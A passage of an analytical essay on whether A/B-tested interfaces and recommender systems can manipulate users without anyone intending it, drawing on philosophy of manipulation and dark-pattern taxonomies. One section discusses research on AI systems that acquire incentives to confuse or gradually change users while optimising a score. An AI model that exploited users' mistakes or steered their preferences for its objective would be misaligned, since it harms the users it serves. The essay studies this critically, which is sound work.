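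Following people's stated wishes also has drawbacks. The researchers simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the participant's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed roughly the same.

The audit covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also rated about twenty tweets one after another, which may have tired them and is not how people normally read a feed. The algorithm's earlier recommendations had probably influenced whom they followed, and therefore what appeared even in their chronological feed. Above all, a tweet can be angry without deceiving anyone. The audit shows a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want, but it doesn't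 show that the ranking manipulated them.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the gap. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of the same platform, by then called X, in September and October 2024. They used a language model to identify which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed, and compared these with the values users said they held. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

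Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted material that fitted their values, but they often replied in order to disagree. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions in the study, but if each counted as 27 likes and every other interaction counted as one, replies would make up about two thirds of the weighted total. A user who keeps arguing with posts she dislikes would then see more of them.

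The researchers have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on personal engagement come from only 149 people. If the explanation is right, the ranking could work against users' values without anyone wanting it to. Someone chose a high weight for replies, but the aim could have been to encourage conversation, and neither study includes evidence of what the company's engineers intended.

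### Why direct evidence is rare

None of these cases documents the whole sequence, in which a manipulative feature wins a test and the company releases it without anyone intending it to be manipulative. The companies that run the tests hold most of the evidence, and outsiders see very few of the tests. Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential*.

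The few test results that become public are not a random sample. Kohavi and colleagues picked the Bing fault as one of five results that had puzzled them, and Qubit published experiments that helped to advertise its services. Robertson and colleagues could study Upworthy only because the company had reached an agreement with Cornell University, and the archive left out the images Upworthy had tested. A company has little reason to publish a successful test that tricked its customers, while journalists and critics look for embarrassing examples. We therefore can't tell from the public cases what share of all winning designs are manipulative, and it could be higher or lower than the share among these cases.

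As with the consent screen, test results rarely show why people clicked, so even a complete archive might not contain the answer. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test of six designs for a "Find a home" box on Microsoft's property site, which earned a referral fee when visitors clicked through to a partner. The winning design raised revenue by almost 10%, but it may have been easier to use or just easier to click by mistake.

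Researchers also can't infer that testing produced a dark pattern just because the pattern is widespread. Companies copy designs that seem to work for their competitors, as Deceptive Design points out, and some vendors sell ready-made dark patterns that a shop can install with a few lines of code, so a website with a false countdown may never have tested it. Lawsuits sometimes force a company to disclose its test results and internal messages, which can reveal why a team released a design and what it knew about the effect on users.

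## Whether manipulation requires intent

Even complete records would not settle whether manipulation requires intent. Suppose the shopping app with the consent screen had to publish its internal messages, and they confirmed the most innocent explanation, that the designer swapped the buttons to match another screen and the team released the new version without asking why it had won. We would still have to decide whether the company manipulated the 500 users in every 10,000 who got the opposite of what they wanted, or only confused them.

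There is a short argument that it has only confused them:

1. Manipulating someone requires intending to influence them by improper means.
2. Neither the team nor the testing procedure intended to do that.
3. Therefore nobody manipulated the users, although the screen confused them and may have harmed them.

Users could accept this conclusion and still complain that the team was careless. But they would have to give up the accusation of manipulation, which is more serious because people commonly use the word to express moral disapproval, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* observes. A dictionary won't settle the matter, since Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophers still lack a broad theory of what manipulation means and of its moral status.

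### Reasons to require intent

Without an intent requirement, almost anything that misleads people might count as manipulation. The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson give two examples in "Manipulative machines", a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022). In the first, Jane is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a streak of mud for a crack, feels anxious and wants to avoid it. A manipulator might have caused the same false belief and irrational fear, but it would be odd to say that the mud manipulated her. In the second, Daniel has just left a destructive relationship that revolved around alcohol. He sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and starts to want a drink. The stranger is capable of manipulating people but has no intentions towards Daniel.

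Another reason is that people care whether someone else is steering them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Most people can accept that tiredness and habit affect their choices without their noticing, but it is worse to find out that another person has been interfering on purpose. In the debate about free will, *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes a family of views that start from a similar idea, that being subject to another agent's will significantly affects our freedom and responsibility. A user who presses the wrong button on an accidentally confusing screen has made a mistake, but she has not carried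 out anyone else's plan.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk rejects the claim by Susser and his co-authors that manipulation has to be hidden. But he agrees with them that hidden influence does not seem to be manipulation if it is unintentional.

A designer who wanted two screens to match has done something very different from one who set out to trick people. Calling both manipulation could also be unfair to the first designer, because it could make an honest mistake sound like deliberate deception.

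### How much the team has to intend

Premise 1 combines two intentions, to influence someone and to do so improperly. Several philosophers think the intention to influence is enough for manipulation if the influencer also has the wrong attitude.

Marcia Baron, whom Pepp and colleagues quote, compares manipulation to a crime that requires a guilty mind. On her account, a manipulator intends to get another person to do something and shows too little concern for that person as an agent, but doesn't have to think of this as manipulation. The team behind the consent screen could therefore count as manipulators, because they wanted users to press "yes" and never checked whether users knew what they were pressing.

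Carroll and colleagues summarise Baron's view of manipulation as an aim combined with recklessness about how to achieve it. Whether the team was reckless depends on what it had reason to expect. A team that has read complaints about accidental sign-ups and ignored them is easier to call reckless than one that has never come across the problem. If the team ran the test only to check that the matching layout did no damage, it may not have aimed to get anyone to agree.

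Kate Manne argues that the motive behind manipulation can be unconscious. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan has no conscious wish to make them feel guilty, but Manne still considers her behaviour manipulative. A company can resemble Joan if it pays bonuses for opt-ins and nobody there ever mentions tricking users. But unlike Joan, a bonus scheme has no mind in which an unconscious motive could exist.

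Klenk gives the most precise version of this approach. On his account, a person M aims to manipulate another person S if and only if

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something through some method, and
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A reason to accept marketing emails might be that they contain discounts on things the user buys anyway. Klenk explains that the second condition is met when the manipulator would have chosen the same method even if that method had not revealed such reasons. The team fits this description because it chose the layout that got more opt-ins, and would have done so whether the layout informed users about discounts or just led them to tap the wrong button by accident.

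Klenk originally called this attitude carelessness. He now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" made readers imagine lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care. "Indifference" also suits A/B testing better, because a team can spend weeks getting its sample sizes right without taking any interest in why people click.

Klenk's account covers too much. A team that makes a button bigger because big buttons get more clicks is usually just as indifferent to users' reasons, so almost any design chosen purely on clicks would involve manipulation. Klenk can accept this, because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition and thinks that parents often manipulate young children permissibly. But then calling the consent screen manipulative is only a weak criticism of it.

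Klenk's account also makes whether a team has manipulated users depend on the team's attitude. If a more conscientious team surveys users, gets a misleadingly reassuring answer and releases the same screen, then on his account it has not manipulated anyone. The account still requires an aim, so it does not directly cover software that writes, tests and releases variants by itself.

### Effects that explain why a design is there

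Pepp and colleagues propose a condition that excludes the mud without mentioning intent. They suggest that a feature's influence on someone is manipulation only if the feature is there partly because it tends to influence her, or others like her, in that way. The mud's resemblance to a crack can frighten superstitious people, and the stranger's resemblance to Daniel's former partner makes Daniel want to drink, but neither resemblance exists because of its effect. Facebook's advertising system, by contrast, shows someone an ad because she is likely to click on it, which depends on how the ad is likely to affect her attitudes and decisions.

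The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a clear and honest ad may also be on the screen because it works. Pepp and colleagues would combine it with an account of which influences are bad. One candidate is Anne Barnhill's account, in which manipulation makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, usually against that person's interests.

A story in *Manipulative Actions* helps show what the condition rules out. The students of B. F. Skinner, a psychologist known for training animals with rewards, supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door. Before long he was lecturing from the hallway. If the students had instead looked up more often when he stood near the door simply because the light was better there and they could see him, Skinner might still have ended up in the hallway, but the students would not have manipulated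 him. Pepp and colleagues' condition gives the same result, since the effect on Skinner is no longer the reason the students look up.

In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk similarly suggests looking at all non-accidental influence, including influence that a technical function explains. YouTube's recommender optimises for engagement, so its influence on people is not accidental, even though it "wants" them to watch for longer only in a metaphorical sense.

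Many philosophers explain biological functions in much the same way. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Ruth Millikan added a history of copying, so that a feature's function is whatever earlier copies did that caused more copies to be made. An effect that explains why a feature was kept is called a selected effect.

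Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte define deception as something whose function is to misinform, whether or not anyone intends it to. Hoverflies, for example, are harmless but have stripes like a wasp's. Birds mistook their striped ancestors for wasps and left them alone, which is why hoverflies still have stripes. The stripes' function is to misinform birds, even though hoverflies don't intend to fool them.

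To see how this applies to software, compare two apps with identical consent screens. In one, a bug swaps the buttons and nobody notices for a year. In the other, the swap wins an A/B test and the team keeps it for the extra opt-ins. The accounts differ on which of them is manipulation:

| What manipulation requires | Unnoticed bug | Screen kept for its opt-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to influence by improper means | No | No |
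| An aim, with too little concern for the user as an agent | No | Probably |
| An aim, with indifference to the user's reasons | No | Yes |
| A harmful influence, whatever its origin | Yes | Yes |
| A harmful influence that helps explain why the screen is there | No | Yes, if confusion raised the opt-ins |

The two screens do the same harm, but the bug will probably stay fixed once someone repairs it. Fixing the other screen lowers opt-ins by three percentage points, so the next designer who happens to try the swap will win the A/B test with it again.

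This is roughly why Pepp and colleagues think a concept of manipulation without intent would be useful. Chance influences like the mud are too many and too varied to be worth preventing one by one, while a lasting source of bad influence can be identified and blocked. Regulators would also not have to make fallible judgments about what people were thinking. These arguments are about which concept would serve us best, and Pepp and colleagues don't claim to have shown that people already use the word "manipulation" this way. Someone who insists on intent can therefore say that calling a screen "manipulative" is not literally correct, just as a thermometer doesn't literally "tell" us the temperature.

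The selected-effect account also implies that a design can become manipulative without changing. During the A/B test, users see version B because software has assigned it to them at random. After the release, they see it because it increased opt-ins. So if 400 people sign up by mistake during the test and another 400 do the same a week later, after the release, the account counts only the second group as manipulated. The first striped hoverfly raises the same problem, because its stripes had not yet been selected for their effect on predators. Treating the two groups differently seems tolerable if "manipulative" describes why a design persists, but not if it describes what happened to the user.

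Klenk's chapter in the same collection starts from the user instead. He separates manipulating from being manipulated, and argues that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it. On this view, if users have a right to a clear question, everyone who signed up by mistake was manipulated, whether they saw the tested screen or the bug. This treats identical experiences alike, but it no longer separates the bug from the tested screen, and it leaves us to work out what companies owe their users.

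The selected-effect account seems the most useful for judging designs, because it identifies the ones that will keep recurring. It doesn't show that anyone deserves blame, which still depends on what people knew and wanted. The fairness worry is therefore a reason to judge the design separately from the team behind it. The worry about being subject to someone else's will is harder to answer, and anyone who thinks it is the whole point of the concept of manipulation will still require intent.

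A team that did not set out to mislead users may later learn that its design misleads them, through complaints or when a new employee asks why opt-ins jumped. If the team knows the extra opt-ins are mistakes and keeps the screen to get them, it is using those mistakes as a means to an end. That seems to be enough to count as intending them, though the law distinguishes intent from knowledge in its own way.

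### Selected for confusion or only for clicks

The team might object that it selected version B for clicks and that the confusion just came with them. The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* helps here. In his example, balls of different sizes fall through a toy with layers of holes, which get smaller with each lower layer. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because colour had no effect on which balls got through.

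Whether confusion is like size or like colour depends on whether it caused the clicks, not on what the team was counting. In the consent example, the entire gain came from people pressing the wrong button, so confusion got version B through the test, just as small size got the balls through the holes. On a different page, a version might win because of its clear new headline while also containing a confusing footnote that nobody reads, and that confusion would be like colour.

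The Price equation can't by itself distinguish confusion that helps a variant win from confusion that only tends to accompany something else that does. Its covariance is positive in both cases if the more confusing variants tend to win.

A more direct method tests whether the screen would still have won if users had understood it. The team could show version B to another group, follow each choice with a plain message saying what the user just chose, and let people change their answer. In the invented example, the 400 who signed up by mistake would back out and the 100 who missed out would sign up. Version B would then have 2,000 opt-ins, the same as version A, so it would not have won.

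The same question can be used to tell true scarcity messages from false ones, because a shopper who knows how much stock is left has a reason to hurry only if little remains.

The test has trouble with mixed cases. Suppose that a new screen gains 300 opt-ins over the old one, half because it describes the emails better and half because misplaced buttons confuse users. Without the confusion, it would still win by 2,150 opt-ins to 2,000, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. Pepp and colleagues require only that the influence *partly* explains why the feature is there, so this screen could meet their condition even though it passes the counterfactual test. Asking what share of the gain disappears when users understand the screen would be more informative.

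"Understood" should mean that users know what the options are and what will happen if they choose them. If it meant knowing all the psychology behind the design, harmless designs would fail too. Someone who learns that a designer chose a button's colour to catch her eye might refuse to press it out of irritation, even though the colour never misled her.

### Whether the optimizer intends anything

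Premise 2 also assumes that the optimizer has no intentions. Carroll and colleagues examine how AI systems might manipulate people without their designers intending it. They describe four axes that a definition of manipulation can draw on (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but don't settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. Carroll and colleagues make this more precise with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. A system has an incentive to control a variable X if its actions can affect its score through X. In the consent test, the layout affects how confused people are, and their confusion affects how many opt in, so the system has an incentive to confuse them. A system with this incentive may not act on it. Manipulative behaviour doesn't strictly require an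 incentive either, since an untrained system acting at random could, with extremely low probability, behave manipulatively.

For intent, Carroll and colleagues ask whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for its safety. Henry Ashton, one of the co-authors, has proposed a definition of algorithmic intent inspired by criminal law. By their summary, a system intends a result through an action if

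1. it could have acted differently,
2. it can observe when the result occurs,
3. it foresees that the action will cause the result, and
4. the result benefits it.

Suppose the system is the one-off A/B test together with the rule that the higher score wins. It has an alternative, because it could keep version A. It records opt-ins and "benefits" from them in the sense that they are its score. After the test, one might even say that it foresees an opt-in rate of 23%. So with some generosity we could say that it intends more opt-ins. But it does not measure or predict confusion, so on Ashton's definition it does not intend to confuse anyone, and Premise 2 holds for the one-off test.

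That claim is less secure for a trained policy, a learned rule that chooses an action for each user based on what the system knows about them. *Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) explains the difference using a cafeteria. Putting the salad at eye level may nudge everyone towards it, but websites and apps can rearrange the whole cafeteria for each person who walks in.

On the consent screen, swapping the buttons raises opt-ins only where fewer than half of users want the emails. Suppose that 10% of users want them in one half of the user base and 70% in the other, and that the swap makes 5% of each group press the wrong button. The swap then raises opt-ins by four percentage points in the reluctant group and lowers them by two in the keen one. An A/B test that gives everyone the same screen finds an average gain of one point. A trained policy can learn to swap the buttons only for the reluctant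 group, for an overall gain of two points.

Such a policy would use the confusing layout only on people who mostly want to say no. A person who did that would seem to know what the layout was for, but the policy might contain no representation of confusion, only a learned link between certain users and a higher score. Ashton's third condition requires foresight, and Carroll and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot access a system's model of the world, if it has one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which Carroll and colleagues also discuss, has the same difficulty because it requires the action to be at least as good as any alternative according to the system's own world model and goals.

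Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent by its behaviour, roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this definition could help to measure intent. If a system changes its behaviour in ways that preserve its influence on someone, the influence looks planned.

Suppose that users get used to the new button positions and stop making mistakes. After a one-off test, version B stays on the site. A bandit algorithm still running would show it less often, and a policy that keeps learning might find another layout that causes mistakes. A company that runs one test after another also adapts, though more slowly, because confusing variants stop winning tests once they no longer work. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt, in another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, argue that manipulation by systems that maximise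 engagement is best understood as emergent and more like collective action than any individual's plan.

A defender of the original argument can reply that none of this is intent in the sense used in premise 1. If intending to manipulate someone requires understanding what one is doing to them, then a system that merely adapts has no such intent. This reply may well be right, but it makes premise 2 easy to defend by making premise 1 more demanding, and the objections to premise 1 remain.

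The time over which a system optimises also matters. As Carroll and colleagues note, a recommender can't make someone addicted in a single step, but a sufficiently capable one optimising over many steps could gradually change what the person does. An A/B test of a single screen can't carry out such a sequence, although a series of tests can move a product in the same direction.

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The consent screen is an odd case, because the users don't know what is happening to them and neither does the team. Hiddenness is also a poor sign of manipulation by itself. One of Klenk's examples against requiring it is a father who openly makes his daughter feel guilty until she cancels a trip to New York. Asking people whether a system has influenced them is also unreliable, partly because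 the question encourages them to say yes.

Harm doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but measuring it requires a comparison. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. A/B testing is well suited to this comparison because the users who still see version A show what would have happened without the change. But the team has to measure whether people are better off, not just whether they press "yes". The comparison is harder for a recommender that someone has used for years. Her tastes and beliefs would have changed anyway, and some of the changes it caused may have been good for her, so comparing her with the person she was when she signed up is not enough.

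## How dark pattern taxonomies treat unintended cases

Philosophers haven't agreed about intent, but researchers who catalogue dark patterns need a definition to decide which designs to include. The researchers' definitions differ in how they treat designs that nobody meant to be manipulative. These differences affect software trained to detect dark patterns, because the people who label its training examples work from a taxonomy, a list of types with a definition for each.

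### Where intent enters the definitions

Brignull's 2010 definition excludes unintended designs. *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018) quotes his description of a dark pattern as an interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things" and his statement that such interfaces "are not mistakes". In a later speech to the Federal Trade Commission, which Google's *Unpacking deceptive designs* quotes, he described a trick that gets users to do something they would not have done "if they had understood it or had a choice at the time". This version depends mainly on what users understood, and only the word "trick" still suggests intent.

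In *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games*, Zagal, Björk and Lewis (2013) first defined dark patterns as patterns that a game's creator uses intentionally to give players a negative experience. They then excluded experiences that players consent to, because some people choose to play Painstation, which gives them electric shocks. They also required the experience to be against players' best interests, because some games deceive players for the players' enjoyment. The horror game Eternal Darkness, for example, displays a fake message that it has deleted a saved game.

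Zagal and colleagues made intent a condition for dark patterns from their first draft to their last, because they wanted to distinguish "Bad Design" from "Designing for Bad". Yet the questions they offer for recognising a dark pattern are almost all about players, such as how likely players are to regret the money they spent or to feel that they wasted their time. In FarmVille, crops wither if the player doesn't come back to harvest them, in most cases within a day. The questions help to show whether this timetable is bad for players, but not why the designers chose it. Zagal and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell an honest mistake from an intended result.

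Gray and colleagues put intent into some parts of their taxonomy and left it out of others. Their general definition covers cases where designers use their knowledge of human behaviour to build in deceptive functions that are not in the user's best interest. They then sorted 118 examples, mostly from social media and designers' blogs, into five strategies:

- Nagging interrupts users repeatedly with something they did not ask for.
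- Obstruction makes a process harder than it needs to be, "with the intent of dissuading certain action(s)".
- Sneaking is an attempt to hide, disguise or delay relevant information.
- Interface interference gives some actions an advantage over others, which confuses users or hides their options.
- Forced action requires users to do one thing before they can do another.

The definition of obstruction mentions intent outright and the definition of sneaking implies it, while the other three mostly describe what the interface does. Gray and colleagues ask whether a pattern has to be malicious to be dark, and whether a design made in good faith for one audience can become dark when a wider audience uses it, but they do not settle either question.

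A year later, *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) left the designer's state of mind out of its definition. It defines dark patterns as design choices that benefit an online service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they might not make if they were fully informed and able to choose alternatives. It also describes them by five characteristics, each phrased as a question about the interface, such as whether it creates false beliefs or makes one choice harder than another. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) reviewed the literature and found a set of related concerns but no consistent definition. As *Beyond Dark Patterns* (Caragay, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) summarises it, the 2021 paper proposes that dark patterns alter the choices or information presented to users in ways that disadvantage them.

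*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ontology, or structured vocabulary, that merges ten regulatory and academic taxonomies into 64 types with standard definitions. Its three levels run from general strategies to context-specific types, according to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise* (2025). None of the levels covers how a design came about, so identical screens should fall under the same type unless that type's definition mentions a purpose.

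Dickinson's name for unintended cases, "accidental dark patterns", is the most direct. He lists five kinds, including the confusing wording and hidden buttons already described, and reminders that keep coming back. Instagram, for example, has asked users to turn on notifications with only "Not Now" and "OK" as possible answers. Gray and colleagues classify this prompt as nagging, while Dickinson considers it a borderline case. The wording presents notifications as optional, but the prompt returns after users decline and has no "Never" button, so they may conclude that they have to agree. Dickinson's background section still describes dark patterns as "designed" to trick, pressure or inconvenience people, which, read literally, would rule out accidental ones.

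### Antipatterns

Authors who insist on intent usually use a different term, such as "antipattern", for bad designs that lack it. Software engineers began using the word in the 1990s for a common but poor solution to a recurring problem. In interface design, it roughly means a mistake that many people make. Zagal and colleagues give the example of a long game that doesn't let players save their progress. Leaving out this feature was reasonable on early arcade machines and consoles, which could not store progress, but today it would be an avoidable error.

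According to Dickinson's summary, Mirnig and Tscheligi distinguish dark patterns from antipatterns mainly by intent. Designers build dark patterns on purpose to work against users' interests, while antipatterns are just poor solutions. Gray and colleagues report that practitioners use the two terms in much the same way, assuming malice behind dark patterns and lack of skill behind antipatterns. They connect this distinction with Hanlon's razor, the saying that one should never attribute to malice what stupidity can adequately explain.

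A screen that wins an A/B test by confusing people doesn't fit well as either a dark pattern or an ordinary antipattern. Nobody meant it to work against users, so it is not a dark pattern by Mirnig and Tscheligi's distinction. But it isn't a poor solution for the company either. The consent screen with the swapped buttons raised opt-ins by 15%, and the team released it for that reason. Engineers usually want to fix an antipattern when they discover it, because it causes trouble for them as well as for users, but a company that discovers why its consent screen won has a financial reason to leave it alone. Hanlon's razor can therefore mislead people who treat malice and stupidity as the only explanations.

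### Two identical screens

Suppose that two companies use the same consent screen, identical to the pixel. At the first company, a designer put "yes" where people expect "no" in order to catch those who tap by habit. At the second, a designer moved the buttons to match another screen in the app, and the new version won an A/B test. Each screen signs up 400 people in every 10,000 who didn't want the emails. The definitions classify them as follows:

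| Source of the definition | Is the screen drawn to deceive a dark pattern? | Is the test winner a dark pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Brignull, 2010 | Yes | No |
| Brignull's later speech | Yes | Probably |
| Zagal and colleagues, if the app is a game | Yes | No |
| Gray and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | Unclear |
| Mirnig and Tscheligi | Yes | No |
| Mathur and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021 | Yes | Yes |
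| Gray and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Probably |
| Dickinson | Yes | Yes, an accidental one |

Different parts of the 2018 taxonomy give different answers. It includes an example from the mobile game Two Dots that works almost exactly like the consent screen. A button for buying more moves appears where players normally find the button for a new game, so some press it by habit. Gray and colleagues class this as "bait and switch", in which an action has a different and probably unwanted result. That description fits both consent screens. But the taxonomy places bait and switch under sneaking, which is an *attempt* to hide something, and the second company didn't try to hide anything.

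An outside observer could examine these screens in several ways without learning which company had meant to deceive people. She could ask users afterwards what they thought they had chosen, and find the same confusion at both companies. She could compare the layout with older versions of the app or with other apps. If the screen had a countdown, she could reload the page to see whether it restarted.

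Outsiders occasionally find evidence of intent. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside suppliers that provided shopping websites with dark patterns, and two of them openly advertised features that made deceptive messages possible. A shop that buys such a feature for that purpose can hardly claim the deception was accidental. Zagal and colleagues drew partly on professional designers' accounts of how to make money from social games. Such accounts are good evidence that some designers use a technique deliberately, but not that the designers of a particular game did.

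### Classifying by visible features

One way to avoid guessing at intent is to classify designs by what people can see. A pre-ticked box or a decline button in pale grey text counts as a dark pattern regardless of who put it there or why. This approach also works on a large scale. Mathur and colleagues used software to visit about 53,000 product pages and group similar pieces of text, which experts then inspected. They found 1,818 dark patterns on about 11% of the shopping sites they studied.

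Checking a design against a taxonomy fails when the manipulation is not yet on the list. The version of Brignull's list that Gray and colleagues started from had eleven types and no entry for nagging, while the 2024 ontology has 64. An optimizer that recombines page elements or writes new messages isn't limited to known tricks, so testing could easily produce a form that nobody has named.

Even the consent screen is hard to recognise as a dark pattern from a picture, which shows a clear question and two legible buttons. The trouble comes from where people expect the buttons to be, which depends on other screens and users' habits. The crawl by Mathur and colleagues would have missed it because their software analysed only text, not layout or colour, so they describe their count as a lower bound.

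Caragay and colleagues argue that any list of bad designs is bound to be incomplete, and propose cataloguing normal ones instead, such as how a shopping cart or a subscription usually works. They call a design dark if it departs from what users expect and benefits the provider at users' expense. A new trick that met both conditions would count even if nobody had named or intended it.

This proposal is weak because expectations change. Caragay and colleagues point out that most shoppers aren't troubled by offers of overpriced extended warranties because they expect them, and so don't consider them dark. Zagal and colleagues similarly think that a pattern stops being dark once players understand it well enough to consent. That seems right for a sales pitch that people can easily refuse, but it is less convincing for a long cancellation process. If every company copies the same six-screen process,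 customers will come to expect it, but cancelling will take just as long. A catalogue based on expectations would then have to treat the process as normal when it affected the most people.

### Classifying by measured effect

The second repair is to measure what a design does to people. If users choose something they would not have chosen had they understood it, the design counts as a dark pattern, even if it looks harmless and fits no known type. This test covers the consent screen, as long as someone asks users what they meant to do. It would also catch an unfamiliar trick that an optimizer finds.

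A definition based only on a design's effect on users would cover too many designs. Imagine a hospital form with a badly worded box that leads 5% of patients to turn down appointment reminders by mistake. The hospital gains nothing and pays for the missed appointments. Most people would call the form clumsy rather than manipulative. The definitions from Mathur and colleagues and from Caragay and colleagues exclude it, because both also require the design to benefit the service.

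Under that extra condition, the same screen would be a dark pattern in one app and a clumsy form in another. The swapped buttons raise opt-ins where most users don't want the emails and lower them where most do, although just as many people press the wrong button. This may be acceptable to a regulator, since the company with the clumsy form loses opt-ins and will want to fix the screen anyway. But it means that no one can label the screen correctly without knowing something about its users.

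Researchers can also apply the benefit condition too loosely. Dickinson discusses a study by Di Geronimo and colleagues, who found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps. They counted an app whenever its interface seemed "to benefit the system instead of the user". Free apps depend on advertising and data, so many of their ordinary features benefit the provider in this sense. A definition this broad does little to identify the apps that mislead people.

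Yi and Li (2024), in *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation*, reviewed 65 legal and design papers and concluded that the widening scope of the term makes effective regulation harder. Dropping intent from the definition has this drawback because the intent requirement excluded many trivial cases. A minimum effect size could exclude many of them instead. For example, a layout would count if it misled one user in twenty, but not if it misled one in ten thousand. Researchers can estimate these rates without knowing what the designers intended.

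### Classifying by why the company kept the design

The third repair relies on selected effects, which are effects that explain why a feature is still there. Both consent screens count as dark patterns because both companies kept the layout for the extra opt-ins it gained by confusing users. The hospital form does not count, because nobody kept it for the mistakes it caused. Of the three repairs, this one best distinguishes a clumsy design from one that will return after someone fixes it.

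But this criterion depends on records that outsiders rarely have. If a company keeps its test history secret, an observer can see the swapped buttons and measure the confusion, but can't tell whether the layout won a test or came from a designer who never checked. Applied strictly, the criterion would leave most real designs unclassified. It would also give companies a reason not to keep test reports, since those reports are the evidence for the label.

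Some misleading designs have no such history. One of Dickinson's accidental types is the outdated security claim. Suppose an app truthfully states that it encrypts users' messages. Engineers later replace the system with one that doesn't, and nobody updates the text, which now falsely reassures users. No test selected the text for that effect, so the third repair leaves it out, although the misled users would probably want it on the list.

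Deceptive Design's *Types of deceptive pattern* advises readers to find out what a taxonomy is for before criticising it. The same advice applies to the three ways of repairing taxonomies to cover unintended cases. Checking visible features is a way to find suspicious designs among thousands of pages with little effort. An engineer who wants to know whether a problem will come back should ask why the company kept the design. Measured effect together with benefit to the service seems the best of the three tests for deciding whether something is a dark pattern at all, because outsiders can at least investigate both.

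### What a screenshot cannot tell an annotator

Suppose annotators have to label images of cancellation pages using the 2018 definition of obstruction. They can agree that six screens are more than anyone needs, but they also have to decide whether the company made the process long "with the intent" of discouraging people, which the images don't show. They will probably judge by the company's reputation or by how cynical they feel about business.

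A more powerful detector can't solve this problem. Suppose that 100 companies use identical screens and 60 of them meant to deceive. A program that receives only the image has to give all 100 the same answer, so it can classify at most 60 correctly, however many examples it has learned from. If it does better on real screenshots, it must be using another clue, such as a logo, and may have learned which brands the annotators distrust.

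Agreement between annotators is also weak evidence that their labels are correct. If two annotators guess independently and each calls 60% of the screens deliberate, they will agree 52% of the time. If both assume that every company acted deliberately, they will agree every time and still be wrong about 40 companies. Their agreement would look like reliable labelling but would only reflect a shared assumption.

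Researchers have known about this difficulty for some time. A poster by Rossi, Lenzini and colleagues lists how to recognise the "dark intention" among its research questions, and proposes using machine learning to scrutinise interfaces automatically. There is no general way to recognise intention from the interface alone.

The five characteristics from Mathur and colleagues are easier to work with because they don't depend on intent. An annotator can usually see from a single image whether one button is more prominent than another. But a single image isn't enough to judge some of the characteristics. Someone has to reload the page or come back later to find out whether a discount really ends, and ask users what they noticed to find out whether an influence is covert. Annotators should therefore be able to answer "can't tell from this image", and detectors should be trained to give the same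 answer. Otherwise they will have to guess about effects as well as motives.

### Recording intent separately

People who want to keep intent in the definition can reply that it matters for blame, since many readers hear "dark pattern" as an accusation. In *Hell is Paved with Good Intentions*, Mildner, Inkoom and colleagues (2024) use "dark" to mean that the consequences are hidden from users, not to suggest "evilness or mal-intent". This meaning fits unintended cases well, but a company named in a list of dark patterns will probably still feel accused.

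Designers can bear some responsibility for harm they didn't intend. *Backfiring and favouring* (Widdicks, Pargman and Björk, 2020) raises the question of designers' culpability even for antipatterns, and Gray and colleagues ask whether a designer is to blame for harmful effects after learning of them. A single label can't capture these differences in responsibility.

Intent also helps predict what a company will do next. If a regulator bans the swapped buttons, a designer who wanted to trick people will probably look for another trick, perhaps elsewhere in the app, so the regulator needs to watch that company for deliberate evasion. A team that never wanted to trick anyone may accept the correction at once, but its A/B tests could still produce another confusing screen, so it has to change how it chooses the winning design.

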